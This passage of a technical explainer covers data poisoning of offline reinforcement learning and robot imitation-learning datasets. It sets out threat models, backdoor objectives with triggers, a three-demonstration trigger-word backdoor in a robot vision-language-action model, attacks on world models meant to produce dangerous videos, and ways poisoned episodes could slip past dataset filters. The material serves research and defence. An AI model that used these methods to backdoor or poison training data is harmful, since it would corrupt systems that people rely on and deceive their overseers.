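# Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets and Imitation-Learning Demonstrations

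## How does a machine learn from recorded behavior, and what does it mean to poison the record?

Offline reinforcement learning and imitation learning turn recordings of past behavior into a control policy, the rule a machine uses to decide what to do next. The recordings may be a robot's earlier runs, a human operator's demonstrations or the treatment histories of hospital patients. The policy does not act in the world until training is finished. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give medicine as a field where learning from recordings may be the only workable way to train a policy, because a partly trained one cannot be put in charge of treatment. Data poisoning means deliberately altering the recordings before training in order to change how the trained policy behaves.

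A simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, a standard test case in this field, is enough to fix the vocabulary. Its task is to move forward as fast as possible without falling over. At any moment the robot is in a *state* s, roughly its joint angles and speeds. The *action* a is the set of torques that its motors apply. The simulator then returns a *reward* r, a number that rises with forward speed, and the next state s′. One such logged step, (s, a, r, s′), is a *transition*, and the sequence of transitions from one episode, from the first hop to the fall or the time limit, is a *trajectory*. A *policy* π maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with later rewards counting for less:

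return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. The *behavior policy* is the policy that produced the log. It is often unknown and may be a mixture of several policies or people. *Coverage* is how well the log represents the states and actions that another policy would visit.

### Copying the record

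The simplest way to use a log is to imitate it. Behavior cloning treats each recorded state as an input and the recorded action as the correct answer, and fits the policy by ordinary supervised learning. The basic loss, as *Expert or not?* (2025) writes it, is the squared gap between the two, averaged over the dataset D:

minimize over π: E₍s,a₎∼D [(π(s) − a)²]

This formula doesn't include rewards, so an attacker can affect a cloned policy by changing the actions in the log but not by changing the rewards. Suppose nine demonstrations of the same state all apply a torque of 0.5, and an attacker adds a tenth with −0.5. The mean minimizes the squared error, so the policy now applies 0.4 instead of 0.5. A neural network's output also depends on demonstrations of neighboring states, so a real policy won't match this arithmetic exactly, but it will shift in the same direction.

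Small errors in a cloned policy can grow. A slightly wrong torque puts Hopper in a posture that the demonstrator never reached, where the policy has no examples to go by and errs again. Levine and colleagues present a bound on this effect. If the policy errs with probability ε on states like those in the log, the number of mistakes over an episode of H steps can grow as H²ε. If an expert can instead label the states that the learner itself visits, the bound falls to the order of Hε. With ε = 0.001 and H = 1,000, this reduces the bound from about 1,000 mistakes, which would allow an error at every step, to about one. This growth can help an attacker, since a small change that moves the policy away from the recorded states may do more harm than its size suggests.

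### Doing better than the record

A cloned policy's performance depends heavily on the quality of the behavior it copies. Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) instead aims for the largest return that the data can support. If one trajectory leads from A to B and another from B to C, an offline RL method can combine them to go from A to C, even if no recorded trajectory does.

Most methods do this by learning a *Q-function*, Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. They train it toward the *Bellman target*:

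y = r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The target y is the recorded reward plus the value of the best action in the next state, discounted by a factor γ. If the recorded reward is 1, the best next action is worth 50 and γ is 0.99, then y is 50.5. Training reduces the squared difference between y and Q(s, a), the estimated value of taking action a in state s, for each logged transition. Repeating this over the whole log passes information about later rewards back to the earlier decisions that led to them. The policy then picks the action with the highest Q in each state.

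The problem comes from the max, which ranges over every possible action in s′, including torques that nobody ever tried there. The network can only extrapolate values for those. Suppose every action in s′ is truly worth 50, and the network estimates four untried ones at 41, 47, 52 and 60. The errors average to zero, but the max returns 60, so the target becomes 60.4 instead of 50.5. That inflated number then feeds into the target for the preceding state, and so on backward. Worse, training steers the policy toward the actions whose values are most overestimated.

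Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error and measured its effect on Hopper. They trained a standard algorithm on three datasets: a million steps from a noisy agent, the live data of a second agent learning at the same time, and a million steps from an expert. In all three cases, the offline learner did worse than the agent that had collected the data. This happened in every trial of the simultaneous case, even though both agents used the same algorithm and data. With expert data, the learner soon chose actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged. More data does not reliably help. Levine and colleagues reproduce learning curves from another simulated robot, HalfCheetah, in which the return rises and then collapses during training, even with larger datasets.

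An online learner makes the same mistakes but corrects them by acting. It tries the overrated torque, falls over and lowers its estimate. An offline learner cannot test its estimates this way because it trains only on recorded data.

### How the main algorithms respond

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) penalizes the values themselves. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) add a term to the loss that pushes Q down on the actions the current policy favors and up on the actions in the log. They prove that, with a large enough penalty, the policy's estimated value is a lower bound on its true value.

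Other methods keep the policy near the logged actions. Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains a generative model to propose actions that resemble those in the log, adjusts the proposals slightly and takes the one with the highest Q. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021) introduces TD3+BC, which changes little more than one line of an online algorithm called TD3. It chooses the policy that maximizes λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)². The second term is the cloning loss from above, and λ sets the weight of the value estimate relative to that loss.

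Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids evaluating unseen actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) fits a separate state value V(s) to the Q-values of logged actions with an asymmetric squared loss. At τ = 0.9, the loss penalizes setting V too low nine times as heavily as setting it too high, so V settles near the value of the better logged actions. V(s′) then replaces the max in the Bellman target. The policy is trained by weighted imitation, a form of cloning in which each logged action counts in proportion to exp(β(Q − V)), where β sets how strongly the policy favors better actions.

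The decision transformer does not use value functions, and Kostrikov and colleagues group it with methods that train in the style of behavior cloning. It is a sequence model that predicts the next action from past states, past actions and the *return-to-go*, the sum of rewards still to come in the trajectory. At deployment, the operator specifies a high return, and the model produces the actions that went with high returns in the log. One false reward in a trajectory therefore changes the return-to-go at every earlier step.

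The caution in most of these designs is commonly called *pessimism*. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as optimizing a lower bound on performance that penalizes actions leading outside the data. Its forms, they write, include value penalties and staying close to the behavior policy. Pessimism can even let a policy withstand wrong rewards when staying within the logged behavior is most of what the task requires. But it also ties the policy to the log when the log is corrupted. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, warn that holding a policy close to corrupted data can lower performance or pull the policy away from its original objective.

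### What a false record does

Fujimoto and colleagues prove a theorem that shows fairly precisely how a false record affects learning. In the simple case where the Q-function is a table with one entry per state and action, Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values of a substitute world. In that world, the chance of moving from s to s′ under action a is the share of logged (s, a) records that ended in s′. A pair that never occurs in the log keeps its initial value.

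The theorem applies to forged data as well as to the missing data it was used to study. Suppose the log contains four cases of Hopper leaning far forward and pushing off hard, all of which ended in a fall. An attacker adds six records in which the same push leaves the robot upright. In the substitute world, the push now works 60% of the time. The algorithm correctly solves the problem posed by the altered data, so longer training would not fix the result. False rewards enter the same way, since the Bellman target takes r directly from the record. Neural networks generalize between similar states, so with them the damage can spread further or be diluted, and the theorem does not determine which will happen.

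An online learner with the same ten records would try the push, fall, and store the result. After 90 more untampered attempts, the six forged records would make up 6% of the evidence, although an attacker who can tamper with the environment can corrupt the new experience too. In a fixed dataset, the forged share doesn't change. This share is called the *poisoning rate*, and it means little without its unit, since poisoning 1% of transitions and poisoning 1% of trajectories can require very different amounts of access.

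Poisoning differs from a *test-time attack*, which feeds manipulated observations to a policy after training. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction, and note that much of the earlier work on robust offline RL used clean training data and addressed disturbances at evaluation. A defense against one kind of attack may not help against the other. A poisoner may never have access to the deployed machine, and may only have contributed to a public dataset.

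Attackers can want different things from the altered data:

- **Lowering the return.** Any bad policy will do. The attacker succeeds if Hopper falls early or crawls.
- **Installing a chosen policy.** The attacker has particular behavior in mind, such as hopping backward or always preferring one medicine. The measure of success is how closely the learned policy matches that target, and the return may fall a lot, a little or not at all.
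- **Planting a backdoor.** The policy behaves normally until a *trigger* appears, a pattern in what it observes or in the instruction it receives, and then switches to the planted behavior.

Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, write the backdoor goal as a sum for the attacker to minimize:

Σ Dist[π(s), πₙ(s)] + Σ Dist[π(s + δ), π_w(s)]

πₙ is a normal, well-performing policy, π_w is a policy that minimizes return, δ is the trigger, and Dist measures how far apart two policies' action choices are. The first sum keeps the poisoned policy π behaving normally on states without the trigger, and the second makes it fail when the trigger is present. Replacing π_w with another policy gives a backdoor that performs a chosen behavior. A developer who tests the policy before release has a fair chance of noticing a robot that always falls, but will probably miss a backdoor because the test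 episodes do not contain the trigger.

### How researchers measure the damage

Most experiments on these attacks use D4RL (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a public collection of simulated offline RL tasks. It includes mazes, a robot hand, a kitchen, traffic control and driving, but attack studies mostly use the walking robots Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Each robot has several logs of different quality. The "random" log comes from an untrained policy, and "medium" from one whose training stopped partway. "Medium-replay" holds all the data collected while training a policy to that medium level, and "medium-expert" mixes expert and weaker data in equal parts. The logs also differ in size, so poisoning 10% of transitions means altering 10,100 records in Fu and colleagues' medium-replay log for HalfCheetah and 200,000 in the medium-expert one.

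Because raw returns differ between robots, D4RL rescales them:

normalized score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. For HalfCheetah, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reference returns of −280.18 for random and 12,135.0 for expert. One point therefore equals about 124 units of return, and a policy with a return of 4,000 scores 34.5. A poisoned policy that runs backward can do worse than random and score below 0.

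Two features of this setup affect how to read the results. First, offline-trained policies are erratic even on clean data. Fujimoto and Gu found large swings in performance between episodes of the same finished policy, and between evaluations near the end of training, that online-trained policies did not show. A drop of a few points after poisoning may therefore be noise unless the experimenters repeated the training several times. Second, D4RL comes with a clean simulator in which anyone can run the finished policy and see it fail, while a hospital or robotics firm working from logs alone often has no simulator. Fu and colleagues chose simulation partly because estimating a policy's performance from logged data was not yet reliable enough. If the log were poisoned, such an estimate would also rely on the same false records as the policy.

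## Who could corrupt the data, and what could they change?

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they can change and what they know. Without one, it is hard to say what a poisoning result means in practice, because an attack that a dataset's publisher could easily carry out may be impossible for someone who contributes one episode.

### What different attackers can reach

Each transition has four fields (state, action, reward and next state), and different parties control different ones. In a video recommender's log, the action is the video the system chose to show, and viewers supply the reward by watching or skipping it. Fake viewers could falsify rewards and next states but not actions. A person who steers a robot by remote control chooses the actions and, through them, most of the states. Robot demonstrations often have no rewards, but they include camera images and a written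 instruction, and an attacker can hide a trigger in either.

Adding records takes less access than changing them. According to *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), an attacker normally has to break into a database to alter existing records, but can add new ones wherever the victim gathers data from untrusted sources. A dataset's publisher or maintainer can do both without breaking in, and Gong and colleagues count both among the possible attackers in BAFFLE, their backdoor attack on offline RL datasets. In the earlier Hopper example, six forged successes alongside four real falls made a push look 60% reliable. An attacker who could also overwrite the falls with successes would make it look 100% reliable. Deleting the falls would have the same effect, and an attacker who contributed those records can sometimes do this by requesting that their own data be deleted.

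Attackers also differ in what they know. In BAFFLE, the attacker reads the whole dataset but needs no access to the environment or the training run. A *white-box* attacker knows the victim's model well enough to compute its gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the output, while a *black-box* attacker can't compute them. A backdoor requires someone to show its trigger to the deployed system, but an attack that simply lowers the return does not.

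### During collection or afterwards

If an attacker changes Hopper's torque at step 200 during recording, the robot lands differently and every later step in the trajectory changes too, but each step still follows the robot's physics. If the attacker instead edits step 200 in the saved file, step 201 stays the same, so the logged next state may no longer follow from the logged action. A defender who knows the robot's physics could look for such mismatches.

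Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the two cases separately. Let D be a clean dataset and D̃ a poisoned version of it. The attacker may make at most r changes, each of which adds, deletes or alters one unit. In *trajectory-level poisoning* the unit is a whole trajectory, and the attacker can produce any dataset in the set

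B_trj(D, r) = {D̃ : |D ⊖_trj D̃| ≤ r}

where |D ⊖_trj D̃| is the smallest number of trajectory changes that turns D into D̃. In *transition-level poisoning* the unit is a single transition:

B_tra(D, r) = {D̃ : |D ⊖_tra D̃| ≤ r}

With r = 1, a trajectory-level attacker can rewrite all 1,000 steps of an episode, while a transition-level attacker can rewrite one step. Liu and colleagues use the trajectory level for corruption during data collection, because one altered step can affect everything after it. They use the transition level for edits made after collection.

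The choice of unit can change a poisoning rate enormously. Liu and colleagues' HalfCheetah dataset has 2 million transitions in 2,000 trajectories, or about 1,000 steps each. Three attacks on it would count as follows:

| Attack | Transitions altered | Trajectories altered |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite 20 whole trajectories | 20,000 (1%) | 20 (1%) |
| Change 10 steps in every trajectory | 20,000 (1%) | 2,000 (100%) |
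| Change 1 step in every trajectory | 2,000 (0.1%) | 2,000 (100%) |

A defense that tolerates 1% of poisoned trajectories is therefore not guaranteed to work against someone who edits 0.1% of the transitions, if those edits are spread across every trajectory. The percentage of trajectories poisoned also depends on how long they are. The same researchers' datasets for the Atari games Freeway and Breakout also hold 2 million transitions each, but Freeway's are divided into 976 trajectories and Breakout's into 3,648, so one poisoned trajectory is 0.10% of the Freeway dataset's trajectories and 0.03% of Breakout's.

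Researchers usually measure the size of imitation datasets in demonstrations, each of which is one trajectory. One percent of a dataset can be only a few demonstrations, such as three out of 320.

### How recorded behavior reaches a training set

Anyone with a cheap robot arm can now publish demonstrations. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source robotics library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The paper lists the price of one supported type of arm, the SO-100/101, as about €225, and reports that more than 2,200 contributors had shared over 16,000 datasets in the library's format by September 2025. Hugging Face's site held 1,000 robotics datasets in early 2025 and 60,000 by mid-2026, according to the company's *The physical-AI data loop* (2026). The list of robot-data hubs in *Physical AI* (2026) notes that licenses vary among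 LeRobot datasets and that some datasets have restricted access.

Most of these uploads get few downloads. By Cadene and colleagues' counts, datasets for the SO-100 average about 54 downloads each, compared with about 3,200 for the Panda, an arm that features in large laboratory collections. But an unknown publisher can still reach many people. In *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found two accounts with no stated affiliation that had each published a single dataset of 3D objects for robot simulators. One dataset had 37,100 downloads and the other had 12,522. The hosting platforms' published review rules mainly covered malware, copyright and file format.

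Xu and colleagues also made such an object harmful by changing only its collision shape, which the simulator uses to calculate physics but not to draw the object. Policies trained with the altered objects mostly succeeded in simulation, but on a real robot arm their success rate dropped by an average of about 62 percentage points across three objects.

A small upload can end up in a large model's training data when someone pools it with others. In *MolmoAct2*, Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large robot policy that maps camera images and a text instruction to motor actions. Part of its training data came from 1,222 public LeRobot datasets by 377 users, with 38,059 episodes in total, or about 100 per user. They removed datasets with corrupt fields, evaluation runs or unsuitable licenses. They then used a learned reward model to score sampled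 episodes from each remaining dataset, and kept the dataset if the average over the last three was high enough. They designed this filter to catch poor data, not malicious data, and poisoned episodes outside those three would not affect the average.

Fang and colleagues also had a vision-language model write new instructions from sample frames and the original text, because many community labels are useless ("lerobot_test", for example). This might incidentally remove a trigger word, but the model receives the original wording and might copy it.

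Companies also pay people to teleoperate robots and record the results. For the same project, the firm Cortex AI supported the collection of 34,500 demonstrations, totaling more than 720 hours, on a two-armed robot under strict rules on retries and idle time. People inside such an operation already have the access that an outsider would have to steal, which is why Hershkovitz (2026) calls insiders uniquely dangerous in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a review for an Israeli security institute. Aggrieved employees tend to insert obvious errors, while those recruited by a rival or a state plant subtle faults that last.

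Many developers also build datasets from the emails, uploads and other inputs that users send to their systems. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) warned that these developers often have no mechanism to keep malicious contributors out. Recommender logs have the same weakness, and the recorded traces used to train language-model agents can have it too.

### Three poisoned demonstrations among 323

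Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, tested how few poisoned demonstrations could plant a backdoor in a real robot. They used an SO-101 arm and smolVLA, a small open VLA. The arm had to pick up a Lego brick from a random position and place it on a black square. They recorded 400 demonstrations of 15 seconds each and used 320 for training.

Each poisoned episode repeats the first camera images of a clean episode for its full length, puts the trigger word "!Imperio" in front of the instruction, and replaces every action with the same fixed joint position. After a shared first stage of training on clean data, three models were fine-tuned on the same 320 clean episodes plus zero, one or three poisoned ones, respectively. Each model then made 30 attempts with normal instructions and 90 with the trigger word at the front, middle or end of the instruction.

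| Poisoned episodes added | Success with normal instruction | Success with trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0.0% |

With three poisoned episodes, the arm locked into a fixed pose wherever the word appeared in the instruction, although the training data had the word only at the start.

The single-episode result is weaker than it looks. The unfamiliar word alone cut the clean model's success rate from about 50% to 27.8% (25 of 90 attempts), so the poison can account only for the further fall to 6.7% (6 of 90). The poisoned model's predicted movements also stayed close to normal instead of shifting to the fixed pose the attacker had chosen. With one trained model per dataset, some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs. The three-episode result is much more convincing, because the model failed all 90 attempts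 and its output moved toward the attacker's pose.

The attacker doesn't need to know the model's weights or record anything new, but must be able to get episodes into a small training set for a single task, and someone must later be able to put the word into an instruction. A stranger's upload would more plausibly end up in the community data that trains the base model, which Bühler and Schutera did not poison. They calculate that their rate of about 1% would mean about 230 poisoned episodes in a community collection of 22,900, but leave open whether the attack would work at that scale. Their poisoned episodes, which have a frozen image and a constant action, would also be fairly easy to find. Fang and colleagues filtered idle stretches out of another of their datasets, and a similar filter would probably remove these episodes.

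### Safe footage, unsafe training data

Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, designed attacks that would be harder to spot. The attacker is a teleoperation supplier whose demonstrations must look safe and produce a safe policy if the buyer trains on them directly. The harm arises when the buyer generates more training data by feeding the demonstrations into a *world model*, a network that predicts how a scene will develop.

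The supplier can alter only the video frames, within a limit on color change, and cannot change the buyer's prompts, the rewards, or the world model's weights. But the supplier needs white-box access to the model. Rathbun and colleagues defend this assumption by citing the cost of training a world model. The one they attacked, Cosmos-Predict 2.5, was trained on 4,096 H100 chips, so most robot developers would probably use a public model.

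Their first attack targets world models that turn an image and a text prompt into a video of a robot doing a task. The attacker adjusts the pixels until the model's internal response to a safe prompt resembles its response to a dangerous one, such as "place the bomb in the gift box". Rathbun and colleagues tried this in simulated scenes with nine dangerous objects. They made 20 videos per object in each setting and judged every video by eye. Averaged over the nine objects, the share of videos that showed the dangerous act was:

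| Camera position | Attack, vague prompt | Attack, specific prompt | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar to the model | 42% | 26% | 1% |
| Familiar to the model | 15% | 4% | 1% |

The results varied widely between objects. With an unfamiliar camera position and a vague prompt, the attack succeeded in every video for a gun but in only 5% for a bottle of oil. A supplier can choose the camera position that favors the attack, but the buyer writes the prompt.

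This experiment generated unsafe videos, but they included impossible grasps and objects that appeared from nowhere. The separate network that infers actions from video also performed poorly on the new scenes. Rathbun and colleagues therefore did not train a VLA on the videos.

Their second attack did affect a finished policy, though in a much simpler setting. Here the world model predicts the next observation from the current one and an action, and a reinforcement learner trains inside it. When the trigger is in view, the altered images garble the predictions unless the learner takes an action the attacker chose. The buyer calculates rewards from the predicted distance to the goal, so the learner earns little when the predictions are garbled and comes to prefer the attacker's action.

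Rathbun and colleagues altered 5% of the starting images for a simulated navigation task and trained five policies. These did as well as clean policies except when the trigger was present, which made them head for a corner and fail. A second world model, r2Dreamer, was much more resistant, and attacking it required a modified method and a poisoning rate of 25%.

### How common assumptions compare with practice

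BAFFLE makes four assumptions that are common in this field: the attacker can read the whole dataset, attach high rewards to bad actions, alter 10% of the data, and later show the trigger to the trained agent.

An attacker can easily read training data that is public, but much of it isn't. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Of these, 71.6% said their training data was not accessible to outsiders, and 6.6% said it was public. Even an attacker who can download every public source may not know which parts a developer will keep.

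The assumption that an attacker can freely edit rewards is more doubtful. BAFFLE depends on it, because the high reward makes the learner prefer the bad action. But a developer can often recalculate the reward from the recorded states and actions. Hopper's forward speed is part of its state, so a developer could easily catch a large reward for a robot that stands still. The buyer in Rathbun and colleagues' second attack calculates all the rewards, so false ones in the supplied data would have no effect. Forged rewards are more plausible where the reward is someone's judgment, such as a customer's rating or a patient's report of pain.

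A dataset's publisher can alter 10% of it almost as easily as 1%, but an outside contributor would find altering 10% difficult. Grosse and colleagues cite a review of 16 poisoning papers, of which 13 altered 10–30% of the training data and three altered more. They also asked practitioners how much of their data came from public sources. About 30% used none, 20.4% used some but less than 10%, and fewer than 10.7% were in the 10–30% range. The public share of a dataset overstates what one outsider could control, since an attacker rarely controls every public source. The survey covered AI in general, not robotics, and about a fifth of respondents left this question blank. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) also treats control of a small fraction as more realistic.

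Poisoning 10% of Fang and colleagues' community data would mean about 3,800 poisoned episodes, as many as 38 average contributors supplied. One person could fabricate that many by editing copies of existing episodes, but a huge upload from a new account might attract attention. The poisoned episodes would also make up only about 3% of the robot examples used in pre-training, because Fang and colleagues drew just 30% of those examples from the community data.

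Some triggers are harder for an attacker to present than others. Xu and colleagues argue that robot arms mostly work in controlled places such as factories, hospitals and homes, where an attacker often cannot plant an object. It is much easier to place a small sign beside a public road, as in Gong and colleagues' example, and a text trigger only requires getting a word into an instruction. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, only 4.7% of respondents gave outsiders access to both the training data and the inputs of the deployed system, though an insider could have access to both.

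### Known incidents

There appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone poisoning the training data of a deployed robot or offline RL system. The attacks described above were all research experiments. Hershkovitz's April 2026 review presents four prominent "real-world" cases of data poisoning, and none involves a robot or a logged control policy. Two are research demonstrations, one on web-scale datasets and one on a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The other two concern language systems. In 2016, Twitter users coordinated to feed abusive content to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. More recently, a Russian-linked network of fake news sites got more than 1,900 links into Wikipedia, a common source of training text for language models.

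The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that attacks have not happened. An attacker may have planted a backdoor but not yet used it, and a robot that fails because of poisoned data may be hard to distinguish from one that was trained poorly.

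## What happens when states, actions, rewards or next states are corrupted?

The four fields of a transition enter training at different points, so errors in them do different kinds of damage. Only the reward and the next state appear in the Bellman target, y = r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the value of the next state.

### How each error enters learning

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a recorded reward that is 1 too high raises the target by 1. If the reward is correct but the recorded next state has a value 100 too high, the target rises by 99. For example, a robot that earns a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted value of 100 if it never falls, and a fallen robot has a value of zero, so replacing a fall with an upright posture is enough to cause an error of that size.

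The error then spreads to earlier steps. If training fits the false record exactly, Q(s, a) is 99 too high. If the overrated action looks best in s, the error is about 98 for a record that leads into s, about 97 one step earlier, and still about 36 a hundred steps back. Nine correct records of the same state and action would reduce the first error from 99 to 9.9. An error that makes an action look too bad often does less harm, because the max can select a decent alternative if one exists.

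If the logged action is false, the target is unchanged but attached to an action the robot did not take. If a strong push kept Hopper upright but the log shows a weak one, the algorithm credits the weak push. Algorithms that copy logged actions also receive a false example to copy. A false state attaches a correct target and action to a posture the robot was not in. The policy also trains on distorted states but receives undistorted ones at deployment. Behavior cloning uses neither rewards nor next states, so only false actions and false states can affect it.

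*Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a log stores each trajectory as one sequence, the next state of one step is also the state of the following step, so changing it corrupts both fields. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats errors in states, actions, rewards and next states all as uncertainty in the Q-value, because every field affects it.

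### Standard algorithms on corrupted logs

Yang and colleagues corrupted one field at a time in a random 30% of the transitions in the medium-replay logs for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. They added noise to every dimension of the states, actions or next states, drawn uniformly from minus one to plus one standard deviation of that dimension. They replaced rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30, because smaller reward errors had done little harm. They ran each trained policy in a clean simulator and averaged the results over four training runs.

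Besides behavior cloning, CQL and IQL, they tested EDAC, MSG and SQL. EDAC and MSG train many Q-networks and lower the value of actions on which the networks disagree. SQL, like IQL, trains its policy by weighted imitation. The scores below are normalized and averaged over the three robots, and the last column gives the average drop in score compared with training on clean data.

| Algorithm | States | Actions | Rewards | Next states | Average loss |
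|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 21.5 | 25.7 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 0.4% |
| EDAC | 1.0 | 77.1 | 15.2 | 0.7 | 68.5% |
| MSG | 2.1 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 7.2 | 61.5% |
| CQL | 23.7 | 50.8 | 57.6 | 9.9 | 42.3% |
| SQL | 3.3 | 64.1 | 42.6 | 25.0 | 45.0% |
| IQL | 33.5 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 18.6 | 31.2% |

Corrupted states and next states reduced the scores of EDAC and MSG to nearly zero. On Walker2d, corrupting 10% of transitions was enough to hurt both badly, unless the corruption was in the actions. With corrupted actions, EDAC was the best of the six methods and scored 100.8 on Hopper. This is probably because its policy follows the Q-values and has no cloning term, so it never copies the false actions.

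Behavior cloning's 0.4% drop in performance overstates its robustness. Half of the tests changed fields that it doesn't use, so its scores there could not change. Its performance was also low to begin with. It averaged 23.7, about the same as EDAC's 23.5, while IQL averaged 43.6 even after losing almost a third of its performance. The gap between behavior cloning and IQL was smaller on the medium-expert logs, which contain better behavior to copy (69.3 versus 81.5).

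Yang and colleagues also tested the decision transformer, which averaged 46.0, slightly above IQL. It scored 51.1 with corrupted states but only 20.7 with corrupted actions. They suggest that using several past steps, instead of a single state, makes it less sensitive to a corrupted state.

IQL was most vulnerable to corrupted next states, scoring 36.7 on HalfCheetah, 17.7 on Walker2d and 1.3 on Hopper. Yang and colleagues examined the Bellman targets after training and found that corrupted next states had produced a heavy-tailed distribution, with far more extreme values than a bell curve, while corrupted rewards had not. Extreme targets have a large influence under the squared loss because an error ten times as large counts a hundred times as much.

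A second mechanism made this worse. IQL keeps two Q-networks and uses the lower estimate, which helped against most of the other corruptions. With false next states, however, this kept pushing the values down until they diverged toward large negative numbers. A version with a single Q-network did better in that case. Yang and colleagues built a repaired algorithm, RIQL, based on these findings, and it averaged 60.0 in the same tests.

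Benchmark scores can also understate the damage. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, found that corruption makes the policy heavy-tailed, so that it gives some probability to poor actions scattered over a wide range. The usual evaluation hides this because it uses only the most probable action. If a developer later lets the policy explore in order to improve it, the policy tries those poor actions.

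### Why weighted imitation is comparatively robust

IQL differs from EDAC both in how it learns values and in how it turns them into a policy. To find out which difference protects IQL from corrupted data, Yang and colleagues ran an ablation, removing one component at a time. They corrupted all four fields of the Hopper and Walker2d logs at a rate of 10% each. Removing IQL's asymmetric value loss lowered the score but left a working policy. When they kept that loss but trained the policy to maximize Q directly, the score fell almost to zero, far below behavior cloning. They concluded that IQL's supervised policy step was the main source of its robustness.

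A small example shows why this step helps. Suppose the log contains three actions for one state, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, all equally good. Weighted imitation gives them equal weight, so the policy outputs their average, 0.5. Suppose a false record then raises the estimated value of 0.6 by 0.5. With β = 3, the setting in these experiments, the weight of that action grows by a factor of e^1.5, about 4.5, and the policy moves to about 0.55. The result stays between 0.4 and 0.6 however wrong the values become. A policy that maximizes Q is not confined to this range and may choose 1.0, an action absent from the log, if the network extrapolates the false value upward.

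In the same example, the protection ends if the attacker falsifies the actions themselves, because the range that confines the policy moves with them. Weighted imitation is evidently not enough either, because SQL also uses it and scored only 3.3 with corrupted states, a tenth of IQL's score.

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about IQL. It bounds how much worse the policy learned from corrupted data can be than the one learned from clean data:

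loss in value ≤ imitation errors + [2R_max/(1 − γ)²] × √(Mζ/N)

The imitation errors are ordinary supervised-learning errors, which usually shrink as the dataset grows. R_max is the largest possible reward, and N is the number of records. ζ is the total corruption over all records. False rewards and next states are measured by how far they move the Bellman target, and false states and actions by the logarithm of how much they distort the action probabilities. M measures coverage. It is an upper limit on how much more often the policies that IQL imitates visit a state and action than that pair appears in the data.

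The theorem needs three assumptions. Both the clean and the corrupted data must have adequate coverage, so that M is finite. Total corruption must grow more slowly than the dataset, so that the last term vanishes. The proof also assumes that value learning finds the correct optimal value function despite the corruption. Yang and colleagues defend this last assumption separately, using a loss function that standard IQL does not use.

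These conditions leave a wide gap between the theorem and the experiments. If an attacker always corrupts 30% of the records by similar amounts, ζ grows in proportion to N and the last term never shrinks. At γ = 0.99, the constant is 20,000 times R_max, while the values of two policies can differ by at most 200 times R_max, so the bound rules nothing out unless Mζ/N is below 0.0001. The bound supports the idea that harm to the policy step vanishes as the amount of corruption does, but it does not explain IQL's scores when 30% of the records are corrupted. The assumption about values also leaves out the step that false next states disrupt.

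### Random and adversarial corruption

For a harder test, Yang and colleagues chose errors to do harm instead of drawing them at random. They first trained an EDAC agent on the clean data to estimate value, then again picked 30% of the transitions at random to corrupt. For states, actions and next states, they used 100 steps of gradient descent to search for the most harmful change within one standard deviation per dimension. When corrupting a state or an action, they minimized the agent's Q-value for the state-action pair. When corrupting a next state, they minimized its value under the agent's policy. For rewards, they reversed the sign without a search.

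| Algorithm | States | Actions | Rewards | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 22.9 | 11.6 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| EDAC | 12.4 | 33.4 | 39.6 | 1.2 |
| MSG | 6.7 | 21.9 | 26.6 | −0.3 |
| CQL | 48.3 | 19.0 | 38.3 | 1.0 |
| SQL | 6.1 | 31.3 | 59.6 | 10.7 |
| IQL | 34.4 | 31.0 | 57.8 | 9.3 |

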